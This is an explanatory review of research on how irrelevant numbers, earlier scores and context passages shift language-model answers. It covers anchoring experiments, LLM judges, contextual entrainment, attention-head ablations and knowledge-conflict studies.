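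The study used six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, three from the Llama family and three from the Qwen family. Each family included a base model trained only to predict text, a version trained to follow instructions, and a version trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The 50 questions came from the Open Anchoring Quest Dataset of human experiments. One question was how old Mahatma Gandhi was when he died. The models received it either alone or after a sentence stating that a slot machine had stopped on 64 or on 79.

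Instead of sampling answers, Owusu and Feldman computed the probability that each model gave to nine fixed candidates, such as 64, 72 and 78. A model's certainty is the highest of those nine probabilities without an anchor. Its accuracy depends on how far its average estimate is from the truth. To measure susceptibility, they used the total variation distance between the probabilities without and with the anchor:

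$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{9} \left|P(y_i \mid \text{no anchor}) - P(y_i \mid \text{anchor})\right|$$

This is the share of total probability that moves from some answers to others. A value of 0.2 means 20% of the probability moved.

Models with higher certainty shifted less. Across all the models, an increase of one standard deviation in certainty went with a drop of about 0.04 in the distance. The drop ranged from 0.017 to 0.084 within the six models, although it was only marginally significant for the Qwen base model. Once the analysis included certainty, accuracy had no significant effect (p = 0.48), so confidently wrong models were about as hard to shift as confidently right ones. The main findings held when Owusu and Feldman extended the test to 99 questions. Citing their work, *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes anchoring as a robustness failure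 and not simply a lack of factual knowledge.

Part of the result follows from the arithmetic of softmax. Suppose there are two possible answers, and an irrelevant number raises the logit of the second by 1. If the model gave each answer 50%, the second rises to 73%, a change of 23 percentage points. If the model gave the first answer 95%, the second rises from 5% to 12.5%, a change of only 7.5 points. The same logit increase has about a third of the effect, whether or not the favored answer is true. Confidence can therefore predict which answers will shift even if the network has no special mechanism for resisting anchors.

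The distance counts movement in any direction, so Owusu and Feldman also checked whether the estimates moved toward the anchor. They found that 82.5% of the shifts did. The correlation between the distance and the size of the shift in the average estimate was 0.63 overall and ranged from 0.42 to 0.70 within single models. High anchors moved the probabilities more than low anchors. The weakest case was the instruction-following Qwen model, whose estimates moved toward low anchors only 50% of the time, no better than chance. For that model, the distance after a low anchor may reflect general instability rather than anchoring.

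Post-training made a model's confidence a more consistent predictor of whether a number in the prompt would shift its estimate. When Owusu and Feldman pooled the two base models, confidence had almost no predictive value, probably because the same level of confidence meant different things in each. In the instruction-following and DeepSeek-trained versions, the relationship was clear even in pooled data. A developer who can read a model's probabilities could use them to flag estimates that a stray number might change. Developers tend to add context for questions on which a model has limited knowledge, and its confidence is often lowest on those questions.

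### Judges that see an earlier score

Developers often use one language model to grade the output of another, and the grading prompt may include a score from an earlier round. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested whether that score affects the new grade. Eight models each graded the same 20 texts of moderate to good quality, five each from summarization, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. Grades ran from 0 to 5, and a 4 or higher counted as acceptance.

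Kapetanovic and colleagues had language models grade the same texts under three conditions. In the first, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the grading criteria. In the second, it added that the text was a revision. In the third, it also gave an attempt number and a prior score, which the researchers drew at random between 0 and 3.99. They tested four randomness settings and made 100 calls for each combination of model, text, condition and setting, for a total of 192,000.

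| Judge | Change in average score | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

Each change is the difference between prompts that included a prior score and prompts with no extra information. The drop in score was statistically distinguishable from zero for every judge except Llama-3.1-8B, but neither of the two increases in acceptance was. The effect was weakest for code review, at −0.05 on average, and strongest for factual questions, at −0.34.

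It is less clear whether the score itself caused the drop, because the prompts with a score also included the attempt number. Kapetanovic and colleagues examined the probabilities of individual scores in selected cases and found that adding the block of information shifted them markedly, but changing the prior score within the range they tested made little further difference. This pattern was clearest in GPT-4.1. With ordinary anchoring, a prior score of 0.5 should pull the judge's grade down much more than 3.5. The judges may instead have responded to the implication that the text had already failed.

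The judge model had no information showing that the scores were random. An earlier score is normally some evidence of quality, and Kapetanovic and colleagues point out that seeing earlier scores can help human raters whose judgments are noisy. But developers usually add a second evaluation to get an independent opinion, and a judge that relies on the first score will repeat some of its errors. In another test, on company data with human labels, a wrong earlier label prevented 48% of error corrections and shifted 10.2% of correct judgments toward the wrong label.

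### Prompts that state how many errors to find

A prompt can also include a number as part of the task. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, Yang (2026) gave six models 123 short passages, each with three to seven language errors according to a human annotator. Some prompts only asked whether the text had errors. Others stated that it had "exactly" a certain number of errors, which was correct, two too high or two too low.

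The error counts stated in the high and low prompts differed by four. GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported an average of 3.3 to 3.7 more errors with the high count than with the low one. This gives an anchoring index of 0.82 to 0.94, calculated with averages instead of medians, which is far above the human range. GPT-5.4 overcounted by an average of 7.3 errors when the prompt gave no count, but reported exactly the stated number for every passage when given the inflated count.

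Two Gemini models' estimates barely shifted, with indexes of about 0.05 and 0.04. Yang doesn't treat this as evidence of robustness, because both models reported too few errors under every prompt, and that underreporting may explain the low indexes.

The count stated in the prompt changed how many errors the models reported much more than how well they found them. For 83 of the passages, Yang asked for a full corrected text and gave it two scores. One compared only the number of errors with the annotator's count, and the other compared the corrections themselves. Stating the true count raised the first score by 0.22 on average and the second by 0.04, both on a scale from 0 to 1. An evaluation that only counts errors would therefore show a large improvement, even though most of it came from the models copying a number from the prompt.

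In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found only one when the prompt gave no count, correctly changing "theirselves" to "themselves". When told there were six, it repeated that correction and reported five errors that did not exist, four of them supposed spaces before punctuation marks. It still missed the other three real errors.

Yang notes that the models may have been following an instruction rather than showing a bias in judgment, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Some response to the number is sensible, since a proofreader told that a text has six errors has good reason to look again after finding one. But the text is much better evidence of how many errors it contains than the stated count is, and looking again doesn't justify reporting errors that aren't there.

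A false number sometimes improved the results. When the prompt understated the number of errors, a score for locating them rose from 0.36 to 0.44 for GPT-4o, from 0.20 to 0.28 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.43 to 0.50 for Claude Haiku 4.5. These models had been reporting too many errors, and the score penalizes false alarms more heavily than missed errors. The low number probably helped by making them drop their more doubtful findings.

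## What happens inside the network when context pulls an answer

A language model raises the score of almost any token that has already appeared in its input, even when the token has nothing to do with the question. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) named this effect contextual entrainment in *Llama See, Llama Do*. It could help explain why an irrelevant number shifts an estimate. Researchers can test such explanations by switching off parts of a network whose parameters are public, which psychologists studying anchoring can't do with a person's brain.

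### Any token in the context gains score

Niu and colleagues put short contexts in front of factual questions, such as what color mangoes are on the inside. The context was a true statement about a related subject (bananas are white inside), a true statement about something else (the capital of Canada is Ottawa), or a single random word ("Promotion"). They measured how the context changed the logits of the correct answer and of the word taken from the context. The table shows averages for Llama-3.1-8B over 15 kinds of fact.

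| Context | Change in logit, word from the context | Probability of that word, without and with context | Change in logit, correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related statement | +4.08 | 0.48%, 3% | +0.75 |
| Unrelated statement | +4.92 | 0.008%, 0.25% | −1.23 |
| Random word | +4.01 | 0.034%, 0.35% | −1.17 |

The random word gained about as much as the word from the related statement, but it started from such a low probability that it would still rarely become the answer. The same pattern appeared in GPT-2 XL and three other Llama models.

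The related statements also helped, because they indicated what kind of answer the question called for. Without context, Llama-3.1-8B continued "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words such as "love" and "football". After a sentence stating that Russia's primary language is Russian, its top answer was "Spanish".

False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. "Japan is in Africa" raised the score of "Africa" as the continent of Greece more than "Japan is in Asia" raised the score of "Asia". A purely mechanical copying process would treat the two sentences alike, so meaning affects the size of entrainment, even though random words can also cause it.

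Researchers already knew of a simpler copying mechanism called induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. If the input contains "Category 40 ids node struction" and later "Category 40 ids node", these heads raise the score of "struction" because it came next the first time. Unlike induction heads, entrainment doesn't need a repeated opening to trigger it. The score of "Promotion" rose even though nothing in the mango question repeated the words around it. A stored note injected as context rarely has the same wording as the user's question, so most notes would have little effect if literal induction were the only copying mechanism.

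### Switching off the entrainment heads

To find out which attention heads cause entrainment, Niu and colleagues gave every head in Llama-3.1-8B a switch that could set its output to zero. The model has 1,024 heads, far too many to try every combination. They therefore treated each switch as a probability and let gradient descent, the method that trains the networks themselves, adjust all the probabilities together. The search minimized roughly this quantity:

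$$\mathcal{L} = \left(\ell_{\text{distracting}} - \ell_{\text{correct}}\right) + \lambda \cdot (\text{share of heads switched off})$$

Here $\ell$ is a logit, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for switching off more heads. Testing heads together matters because one head can take over when another is off, so testing them one at a time can miss both.

The search selected 36 heads for questions about capital cities. The next table gives averages for questions left out of the search. Rank 1 is the model's top choice.

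| | Heads on, no context | Heads on, with context | Heads off, no context | Heads off, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of correct answer | 19.51 | 20.68 | 19.49 | 21.21 |
| Logit of distracting token | 8.75 | 12.99 | 7.87 | 8.01 |
| Average rank of distracting token | 1,757 | 38 | 1,707 | 1,290 |

Adding the context raised the distracting token's logit by 4.24 with the attention heads on, but by only 0.14 with them off. The context still helped the correct answer when the heads were off. The experiment shows that these heads control the distracting token's score, but how many wrong answers they cause remains unknown, because the correct answer ranked first in all four conditions.

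The heads probably do more than copy from the context. In one example, the sentence "The capital city of Germany is Moscow" came before a question about the capital of Nigeria. "Berlin" ranked second and "Moscow" fourth among the possible answers, and switching off the heads lowered them to 53rd and 68th. "Berlin" was not in the sentence, so its high rank must have come from an association with Germany.

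Niu and colleagues describe the side effects as small. Their results support this well for simple addition, spelling correction and translation, where the share of cases with the right answer among the model's top three fell by at most 3 percentage points. The evidence is weaker for other factual questions. The model's top answer was correct less often for the country of a landmark (down from 72% to 54.5%) and the profession suited to a task (down from 67% to 53.5%), but more often for a country's language (up from 37% to 60.3%). They consider this measure too unstable because some questions have several right answers, so they rely on the top three and top ten instead. However, the altered model's reported top-three score is identical to its top-ten score for each of the 15 kinds of fact, which looks like a reporting error.

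The heads also differ by subject. The search selected 30 heads for questions about languages and 110 for questions about which company makes a product. Switching off the heads selected for capital cities worked almost as well on questions about a country's largest city as switching off the heads selected for those questions. On questions about company headquarters, switching off the capital-city heads widened the gap between the correct and distracting logits from 3.94 to 6.81, compared with 14.68 when the heads selected for headquarters were switched off.

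Even for capital cities, the 36 heads are not the only possible set. Five repeat searches selected between 60 and 96 heads each. For any two of these searches, the heads found by both made up 32% to 55% of the heads found by either, compared with 3% to 5% expected from random selection. The network may contain backup heads that can do the same job.

### From single words to whole sentences

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, measured how much putting a sentence in the context raises the probability that a model will repeat it in full. They tested 26 models from seven families on factual questions and on opinion questions from the World Values Survey. In the six models whose attention heads they examined, putting a true statement about another subject in the context raised that statement's average log-probability per token by 2.02, making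 each token about 7.5 times as likely on average.

This measure probably mixes entrainment with induction, because once the model has the first few words of the sentence, the opening has been repeated, and induction heads depend on that repetition.

The study also shows how much context can reduce accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B answered 79.4% of factual questions correctly without context, 44.7% after a true statement about a different subject, and only 22.4% after a false statement about the subject of the question. The version trained to follow instructions fell less, from 79.2% without context to 73% after the true statement and 55.3% after the false one.

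Liu and Chu then looked for heads that matter across different kinds of fact. They ran a separate search for each of 16 kinds and kept the heads selected in at least half of the searches, which came to 2–4% of each model's heads. Switching these off cut the average gain from 2.02 to 1.11, whereas switching off an equal number of random heads barely changed it. Switching off the heads selected for a particular kind of fact cut the gain further, to 0.05, but also lowered accuracy by 6.8 points when there was no context.

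For the shared heads, that drop was 2.3 points. Switching them off raised average accuracy from 60.7% to 64.5% when the prompt contained a true but distracting statement. The statement had lowered accuracy by 16.8 points, so halving entrainment recovered less than a quarter of the loss. Either the remaining entrainment causes most of the loss, or the context also misleads models in other ways.

### Larger models copy random words more

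Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured entrainment in seven Cerebras-GPT models with between 111 million and 13 billion parameters. The gain in logit, $E$, followed a power law in the number of parameters, $N$:

$$E(N) = a \cdot N^{b}$$

Each doubling in model size reduced the gain by about 20% for false statements ($b$ = −0.33) and increased it by about 16% for random words ($b$ = 0.22). From the smallest model to the largest, the measured gain fell from 9.69 to 2.30 for false statements and rose from 0.82 to 1.97 for random words. The Pythia models showed the same trends.

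Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models are better both at copying patterns and at filtering out text that contradicts what they learned in training. A random word doesn't contradict any of that, so the filter doesn't apply. This explanation fits the data, but they did not look inside the networks for two separate processes.

Kukreja and colleagues also used a different kind of false statement from those in *Llama See, Llama Do*. They put "The capital of Germany is Munich" before a question about Germany's capital, while Niu and colleagues asked about a different country. The model can compare the first kind of statement with the answer it learned in training. The question also repeats the statement's wording, which can trigger induction heads and may be why the smallest model showed such a large gain.

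Very large models can still follow false context. In Jeripity Venkata's test, recent commercial models almost always repeated the false sentence. Training to follow the user's prompt may outweigh any filtering that comes with size. Liu and Chu also found a different trend when they scored whole sentences, where the gain for false statements rose slightly with model size.

### Tracing the pull of a number

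Entrainment raises the score of a number that appeared in the prompt, but anchoring also shifts answers that don't repeat that number. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman studied such a case in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options, including the true value, a low anchor and a high anchor. A slot-machine sentence like the one in Owusu and Feldman's earlier study preceded each question and contained one of the two anchors. The model had to answer with a letter from A to I.

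The control prompts contained the same sentence, with the number replaced by a string of X's of the same length in tokens. This kept the rest of the prompt in the same position, whereas deleting the anchor would have shifted it. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman also rotated the options, since models can favor certain letters or positions.

They measured the anchor's pull with the difference between two logits:

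$$m = \text{logit}(\text{correct option}) - \text{logit}(\text{anchor option})$$

If the anchor gains on the correct answer, $m$ falls. It fell in all four models tested, and the average drop ranged from 0.12 for the Llama base model with low anchors to 7.10 for the instruction-following Qwen model with high anchors. Entrainment alone probably doesn't explain this result, because the slot-machine sentence contains the number but not the letter of the matching option, so the network has to connect the two.

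To find where this happens, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman treated the network as a graph. Its nodes are attention heads and feed-forward blocks (the parts of each layer that process each position separately), and its edges are the paths from one component's output to a later component. They estimated the importance of each part of the graph by combining how much its activity differed between the two prompts with how sensitive $m$ was to that activity.

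They then ran the control prompt, kept the top-ranked parts as they were, and replaced all other activity with activity from the anchored run. The test measures how much of the gap the retained parts recover:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{m_{\text{retained}} - m_{\text{anchored}}}{m_{\text{control}} - m_{\text{anchored}}}$$

For example, if $m$ is 3 with the control prompt and 1 with the anchor, a set of parts that gives $m = 2.8$ recovers 90% of the gap. A summary score from 0 to 1 is higher when fewer parts recover more of the gap. The best method for ranking pathways scored 0.92 to 0.97, while the same method applied to single components scored 0.60 to 0.71. Random pathways scored 0.25 to 0.33.

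Pathways work better because one component can affect many later ones. Suppose a head passes the slot-machine number to two later heads, and only one of them affects the choice of letter. Keeping the first head preserves both connections, while keeping only the relevant pathway leaves out the other. Part of the advantage therefore comes from pathways being finer units than components, and earlier studies found it for other tasks too. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that a single "anchoring head" exists.

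About two thirds of the top 5% of pathways were the same for low and high anchors, and pathways selected with one anchor generally worked for the other. A base model and its instruction-following version also shared about two thirds of their top pathways, but the sets were less interchangeable. With low anchors, the Qwen base model's own top pathways recovered 92% of the gap, while those selected in the instruction-following version recovered 29%. A fix aimed at particular pathways might therefore stop working after further training.

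### Early or late in the network

The most important pathways started in the middle and later layers of the Qwen models and in earlier layers of the Llama models. Huang and colleagues had also found effects in early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using causal tracing. They corrupted the input, restored the original activity at one token and layer at a time, and recorded how much of the original answer came back. They traced only this model, on ten questions where it had already shown anchoring, six using the two-step procedure and four using an irrelevant number.

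In the two-step questions, the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only before the middle layers. The model's own reply to the comparison had almost no effect. Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is shallow and occurs mainly while the network combines neighboring tokens into meaningful units.

Ten questions are too few to establish a general rule, and the Qwen results show that the location varies between model families. The early effects also have a simpler explanation. Information about the anchor starts at the anchor's own position, and attention then moves it to later positions. After that, restoring the original position makes little difference, even if the later layers still use the number to choose an answer.

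### Heads and neurons that settle conflicts

When the context contradicts what a model learned in training, the network has two candidate answers. Zhuoran Jin and colleagues proposed in 2024 that some attention heads, called memory heads, promote the answer learned in training, while others, called context heads, promote the one in the prompt. If the heads had such fixed roles, a developer could make the model rely less on its context by switching off the context heads.

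Later work casts doubt on this division. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) reports heads that contribute to both answers at once and argues that standard training encourages such heads to form. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) reports that the same research found that heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly, and that the combined effect of several interventions isn't necessarily the sum of their separate effects. Switching off a "context head" might therefore help with one prompt and backfire with another.

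To find where in the network the two answers diverge, Fouilhé and colleagues also converted each layer's output into token probabilities, as if it were the last layer, and compared the probabilities of the false capital in the prompt and the real one. In all the model families they tested, one capital became clearly more probable than the other only in the second half of the network. This is compatible with the early effects in Llama, since the anchor can affect early layers before either answer becomes clearly more probable.

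Some individual neurons, called entropy neurons, also appear to limit copying. They mainly change how concentrated a model's probabilities are and have less effect on the order of the candidates. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested them with prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". In Phi-1.5, they held each of 12 last-layer neurons, less than 0.2% of that layer's feed-forward neurons, at its average activity.

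This made copying only slightly more common. Among prompts that the model had completed with neither the real answer nor the false one, 2.5% switched to the false answer, compared with 0.3% when the researchers fixed random neurons. The rate was 6.2% in Llama-3-8B. Where Phi-1.5 had given the answer it learned in training, only 0.4% of completions switched. Tighidet and colleagues always took the model's top answer, so they could have missed changes in probability that left the top answer in place. Such changes may be the main effect of neurons that mostly preserve the order of the candidates.

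### Is anchoring unavoidable?

Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, argue that no model that processes text from left to right can be free of anchoring. An anchor placed before the question is visible to every later position, and attention gives it some weight. The network's internal state at the question therefore contains a contribution from the anchor. They conclude that the answer must contain information about the anchor too:

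$$I(\hat{y}; a \mid q) \geq I_{\min} > 0$$

The left side is the mutual information between the answer $\hat{y}$ and the anchor $a$, given the question $q$. It measures how much knowing the anchor reduces uncertainty about the answer.

The last step doesn't follow, because later layers can discard information that earlier layers picked up. For example, a transformer whose final layer always outputs "7" meets the theorem's assumptions, but its answers contain no information about the anchor.

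Even if the theorem held, it would not establish anchoring as Wu and colleagues define it, which requires the estimate to rise with the anchor. Mutual information has no direction, so a model whose estimates moved away from the anchor would also satisfy the inequality. The argument does not depend on left-to-right processing either, because a model that reads in both directions also gives the anchor some attention.

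Wu and colleagues estimate the minimum influence for a typical model at 3.2 nats, though they call this a rough estimate and not a tight bound. The figure can't be a minimum in a standard anchoring experiment with two equally likely anchors, because the answer can contain at most ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, of information about which anchor the model saw.

Another of their theorems concerns how many runs it takes to remove the effects of word or sentence order. Averaging a model's answers over every possible order of $n$ items takes $n!$ runs, which is 40,320 for eight sentences, although a random sample of orders gives an approximation. But every reordered prompt still contains the anchor, so the average can still be anchored.

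Their experiments show widespread anchoring, with rates of 38% to 51% in the six models listed, but these are old models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. In Jhang's tests, random numbers had almost no effect on recent commercial models, which presumably still generate text from left to right. Those tests can't prove that the influence is exactly zero, but they suggest that any minimum the architecture imposes is too small to matter much in practice.

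### What small models can show about large ones

Researchers need access to a model's parameters to switch off its heads or trace its pathways. The experiments above that did this used open models with at most 9 billion parameters. Measuring entrainment is easier because it requires only the model's scores, and researchers have found it in models with between 111 million and 72 billion parameters. Larger models probably have it too, since it appears in so many model families.

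How strongly context will pull a larger model's answers is hard to predict, because the trend with size depends on the type of context and on how researchers measure the effect. The location of the parts responsible for this pull is also hard to predict, because it differs between Qwen and Llama and changes after instruction training.

Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters and found further reasons for caution. In most of the models, false context had less influence on answers about better-known countries, much as Du and colleagues had found in Pythia, but this pattern disappeared in the two largest Qwen3 models. Post-training made Qwen3 models rely less on what they had learned, by 12.7 percentage points on average, but made the instruction-following Ministral-3 models rely on it more, by 20.9 points. In one Qwen3 model, rewording the question changed this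 reliance by 95 points.

Finding a head or pathway in a small model therefore only suggests that a larger model has a similar one. Testing this requires repeating the search in the larger model. If that model is closed, only the company that owns it and anyone it gives access to can do this.

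## Retrieved passages and what the model already knows

A knowledge conflict occurs when the context contradicts what a model learned in training. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) gives a minimal example, in which the sentence "The capital of France is London" comes before a question about France. Researchers can create a conflict with only a prompt, so they can study closed commercial models as well as open ones. Early results seemed to disagree, since some studies found that models ignore the passage and others found that they follow almost any passage.

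### How researchers build a conflict

The basic method is to ask a question without context, record the answer, then ask again with a passage that supports a different answer. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, made such passages by swapping names. In one, the United States declares war on Taiwan in 1917 instead of Germany. Asked whom the US fought in World War I, the model still answered Germany. They summarized such results with the memorization ratio:

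$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers that match the original passage, and $p_s$ is the share that match the altered one. The ratio leaves out all other answers. If a model keeps the original answer 20% of the time, adopts the new one 50% of the time and gives some other answer the rest of the time, its ratio is 0.29.

Longpre and colleagues trained versions of T5, an older type of language model, to answer questions from a retrieved passage. A model trained on search queries kept the original answer up to 20% of the time, and one trained on news questions up to 75%. On questions like those in training, that share rose from under 15% in the smallest model to at least 50% in the largest. Part of this tendency came from training. Retrieved passages often lack the answer, and models trained on less relevant passages ignored the altered ones more often.

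Swapping words in a true passage also produces unconvincing false evidence. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, give the example "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument". Everything except the name still points to Washington, which is what ChatGPT answered. They instead had ChatGPT write false passages from scratch. One describes Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France, with a royal palace, museums and an official website that confirms its status.

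Xie and colleagues also checked that each model held a firm answer that a passage could contradict. They asked the model a question and had it give its answer and the background behind it, then showed it that background and asked again. If the answer changed, they dropped the question. A separate program checked that each passage supported its answer.

The same models received both kinds of passage, so differences between models can't explain the result. Models often kept their own answers when the passage contained a swapped name, but rarely when it was fluent. With two fluent false passages and no passage contradicting them, the memorization ratio on questions about people, places and works was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4.

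The same models kept their own answers more often when the prompt also included a passage supporting those answers. With one passage on each side, the ratio rose to 43% for ChatGPT and 65% for GPT-4, which Xie and colleagues call a strong confirmation bias. That description seems too strong for most of the models, since the eight models scored between 43% and 65% on these questions and a model that favored neither side would score 50%. The evidence is stronger for GPT-4, which kept its own answer half the time even when false passages outnumbered supporting ones two to one.

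### Three regimes

Jeripity Venkata argues that the findings conflict because researchers have been comparing three different situations, which he calls regimes.

- In Regime 1, the model sees one passage, and nothing in the prompt brings up its own answer. The framework predicts that the quality of the passage matters most.
- In Regime 2, the model's own answer and the passage are both explicitly in play, for example because the model has already answered. How firmly the model learned the fact should matter most.
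- In Regime 3, the task determines which source to use, and this should override the other factors.

He tested five models on the 450 questions described earlier, divided into three equal groups by how many Wikipedia views their subjects get. In Regime 2, the model answered the question and then received a message containing the words "New source disagrees" and a false sentence. In Regime 3, he used 100 of the questions and told the model to rely either only on the document or on its own knowledge. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

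| Model | Regime 1, obscure subjects | Regime 1, famous subjects | Regime 2, obscure subjects | Regime 2, famous subjects | Regime 3, "use your own knowledge" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |
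| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |

When the instruction was to use only the document, all five models followed it essentially every time.

Most of these results fit the framework. In Regime 1, fame made little difference except for Llama. In Regime 2, it reduced the influence of the false sentence in every model, though the evidence for Gemini is weak. In a regression, the coefficient for Claude was −0.39 per unit of log page views, so ten times as many views multiply the odds that Claude follows the false sentence by $e^{-0.39 \times 2.3}$, or about 0.4.

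### How well the framework reconciles the findings

Longpre and colleagues found that models tended to keep their memorized answers when a passage contradicted them, while Xie and colleagues found that models tended to accept false passages. According to the framework, the results differ because the passages differed in quality. The best evidence for this is Xie and colleagues' comparison of the two kinds of passage. Jeripity Venkata's experiment didn't test quality because it used only one-line false statements. Longpre and colleagues also used much smaller models with different training, which may explain some of the gap.

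The framework also explains why models resist more when the prompt includes support for their own answer. But Regime 2 covers quite different experiments, since Xie and colleagues added a passage, which is new evidence, while Jeripity Venkata added only the model's earlier answer. When a single message quoted GPT-5.5's answer after the words "You said", the model still adopted the false answer 98.2% of the time. The rate fell to 84% when its own answer appeared as its earlier turn. Contextual entrainment is an unlikely explanation for the drop, because the model's answer was in the context both times. However, only the second version contained the words "New source disagrees", so some of the drop may come from that warning.

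The Regime 3 result has a similar problem. The prompt contained both an instruction for models to use their own knowledge and a warning that the document might contain errors. The warning is information about the source, and a sensible reader would trust the document less because of it.

A further weakness is that Claude's low score without context was typical of the five models, which got only 40% to 62% of the questions right. Many of these conflicts were therefore between a false sentence and a wrong guess. In *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a stricter test. They ask for each fact in three different wordings, count it as known only if the model gets all three right, and exclude facts with mixed results. The timing of the question also matters, because an answer that a model reports as its own while the passage is in its context is not a context-free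 answer (*Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, 2026).

The framework is therefore useful for judging which experiments are comparable, but it hasn't established what causes each regime. The rate at which a model follows context is also hard to interpret without knowing the prompt used to measure it.

### When following the passage is right

Fouilhé and colleagues use the men's football World Cup to show why models should often prefer the context to what they learned in training. Argentina won in 2022 and lost the 2026 final to Spain. A model trained before that final will name Argentina as the champions unless it accepts a passage reporting Spain's win. In a knowledge conflict experiment, accepting that passage would count as following context, just as it would if the passage were false.

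As with numbers, how far a model should follow a passage depends on how reliable each source is. Let $a$ be the chance that the model's own answer is right and $r$ the chance that the passage is right. If their errors are independent, the two disagree, and one of them is right, then:

$$P(\text{passage right}) = \frac{r(1-a)}{r(1-a) + a(1-r)}$$

GPT-5.5 got 62% of the questions right without a passage. Suppose passages are right 90% of the time. When the passage and the model disagree and one of them is right, it is the passage about 85% of the time. For a fact that the model gets right 98% of the time, that figure falls to about 16%. A well-calibrated model would therefore follow passages about obscure subjects and resist those that contradict well-known facts.

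In the single-message test, GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer about as often for questions it had answered correctly (98.2%) as for those it had got wrong (98.3%). Llama 4 Maverick adopted it less often, for 57% of the questions it had answered correctly and 83% of those it had got wrong.

### Known answers that disappear

A passage can displace a model's answer without contradicting it. In *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024) first asked models for individual facts and kept only the ones the models knew. They then added passages that contradicted the fact, complemented it or had nothing to do with the question. On scientific questions, every model did not use its own knowledge in more than 60% of cases. Jeripity Venkata cites this figure for context in general, but it applies to scientific knowledge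 and covers several kinds of passage, not just irrelevant ones.

Cheng and colleagues report separately how models answered questions about people, places and works when the passages were irrelevant. In one example, the model has to name the author of *The Program*, and the passages describe other novelists, such as Cormac McCarthy. Five of the six models chose "unknown" for 48% to 81% of the questions, even though they knew the answers and the prompt told them to use their own knowledge as well. The sixth, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1, chose it for 6%.

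The models still had the knowledge, since all six chose "unknown" less than 5% of the time when told to write out what they knew first. They had apparently treated the question as a reading test, in which "unknown" is a reasonable answer. Xie and colleagues count abstaining as the correct response when no passage supports an answer. In their test, one irrelevant passage led ChatGPT to choose "uncertain" 72% of the time and its own answer only 10% of the time. Llama 2 7B did worse, giving an irrelevant answer 92% of the time.

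Useful but incomplete passages can have the same effect. Cheng and colleagues asked what is eaten by the animal that shares a roost with "Myotis lucifralis", an invented species. Without context, Llama 3.1 70B recognized the name as a bat's and correctly chose a family of moths. With a passage identifying the roosting partner as a real bat, *Myotis nattereri*, it considered the same inference but judged it uncertain. The model relied on the passage and the answer options in 93.5% of a sample of 200 questions that it had answered correctly without context but incorrectly with such a passage.

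### Distraction in newer models

Early research on irrelevant context found clearer failures. In 2023, Shi and colleagues showed that irrelevant information could substantially reduce models' accuracy on arithmetic problems. In 2024, Yoran and colleagues showed that irrelevant retrieved passages could worsen the performance of models that had not been specifically trained to handle them.

Newer models are much harder to distract on average. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of questions from four benchmarks. GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by at most 0.9 percentage points on any of them, and GPT-5.4's by at most 2.1. Results on individual questions were less stable. For each question $i$, Zhang and colleagues calculated $\Delta_i$, the change in how often the model got it right, and then averaged the absolute changes:

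$$\text{instability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|$$

If the success rate rises by 50 points on one question, falls by 50 on another and stays the same on two more, average accuracy doesn't change, but instability is 25 points. They also measured the average drop in success rate among the 10% of questions where it fell most. Random variation inflates both measures, so they subtracted an estimate of how large each would be if the added words had no effect. The table shows results for MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, with reasoning off or at its lowest setting.

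| Model | Accuracy without added text | Change in accuracy (points) | Instability (points) | Drop on worst-hit 10% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
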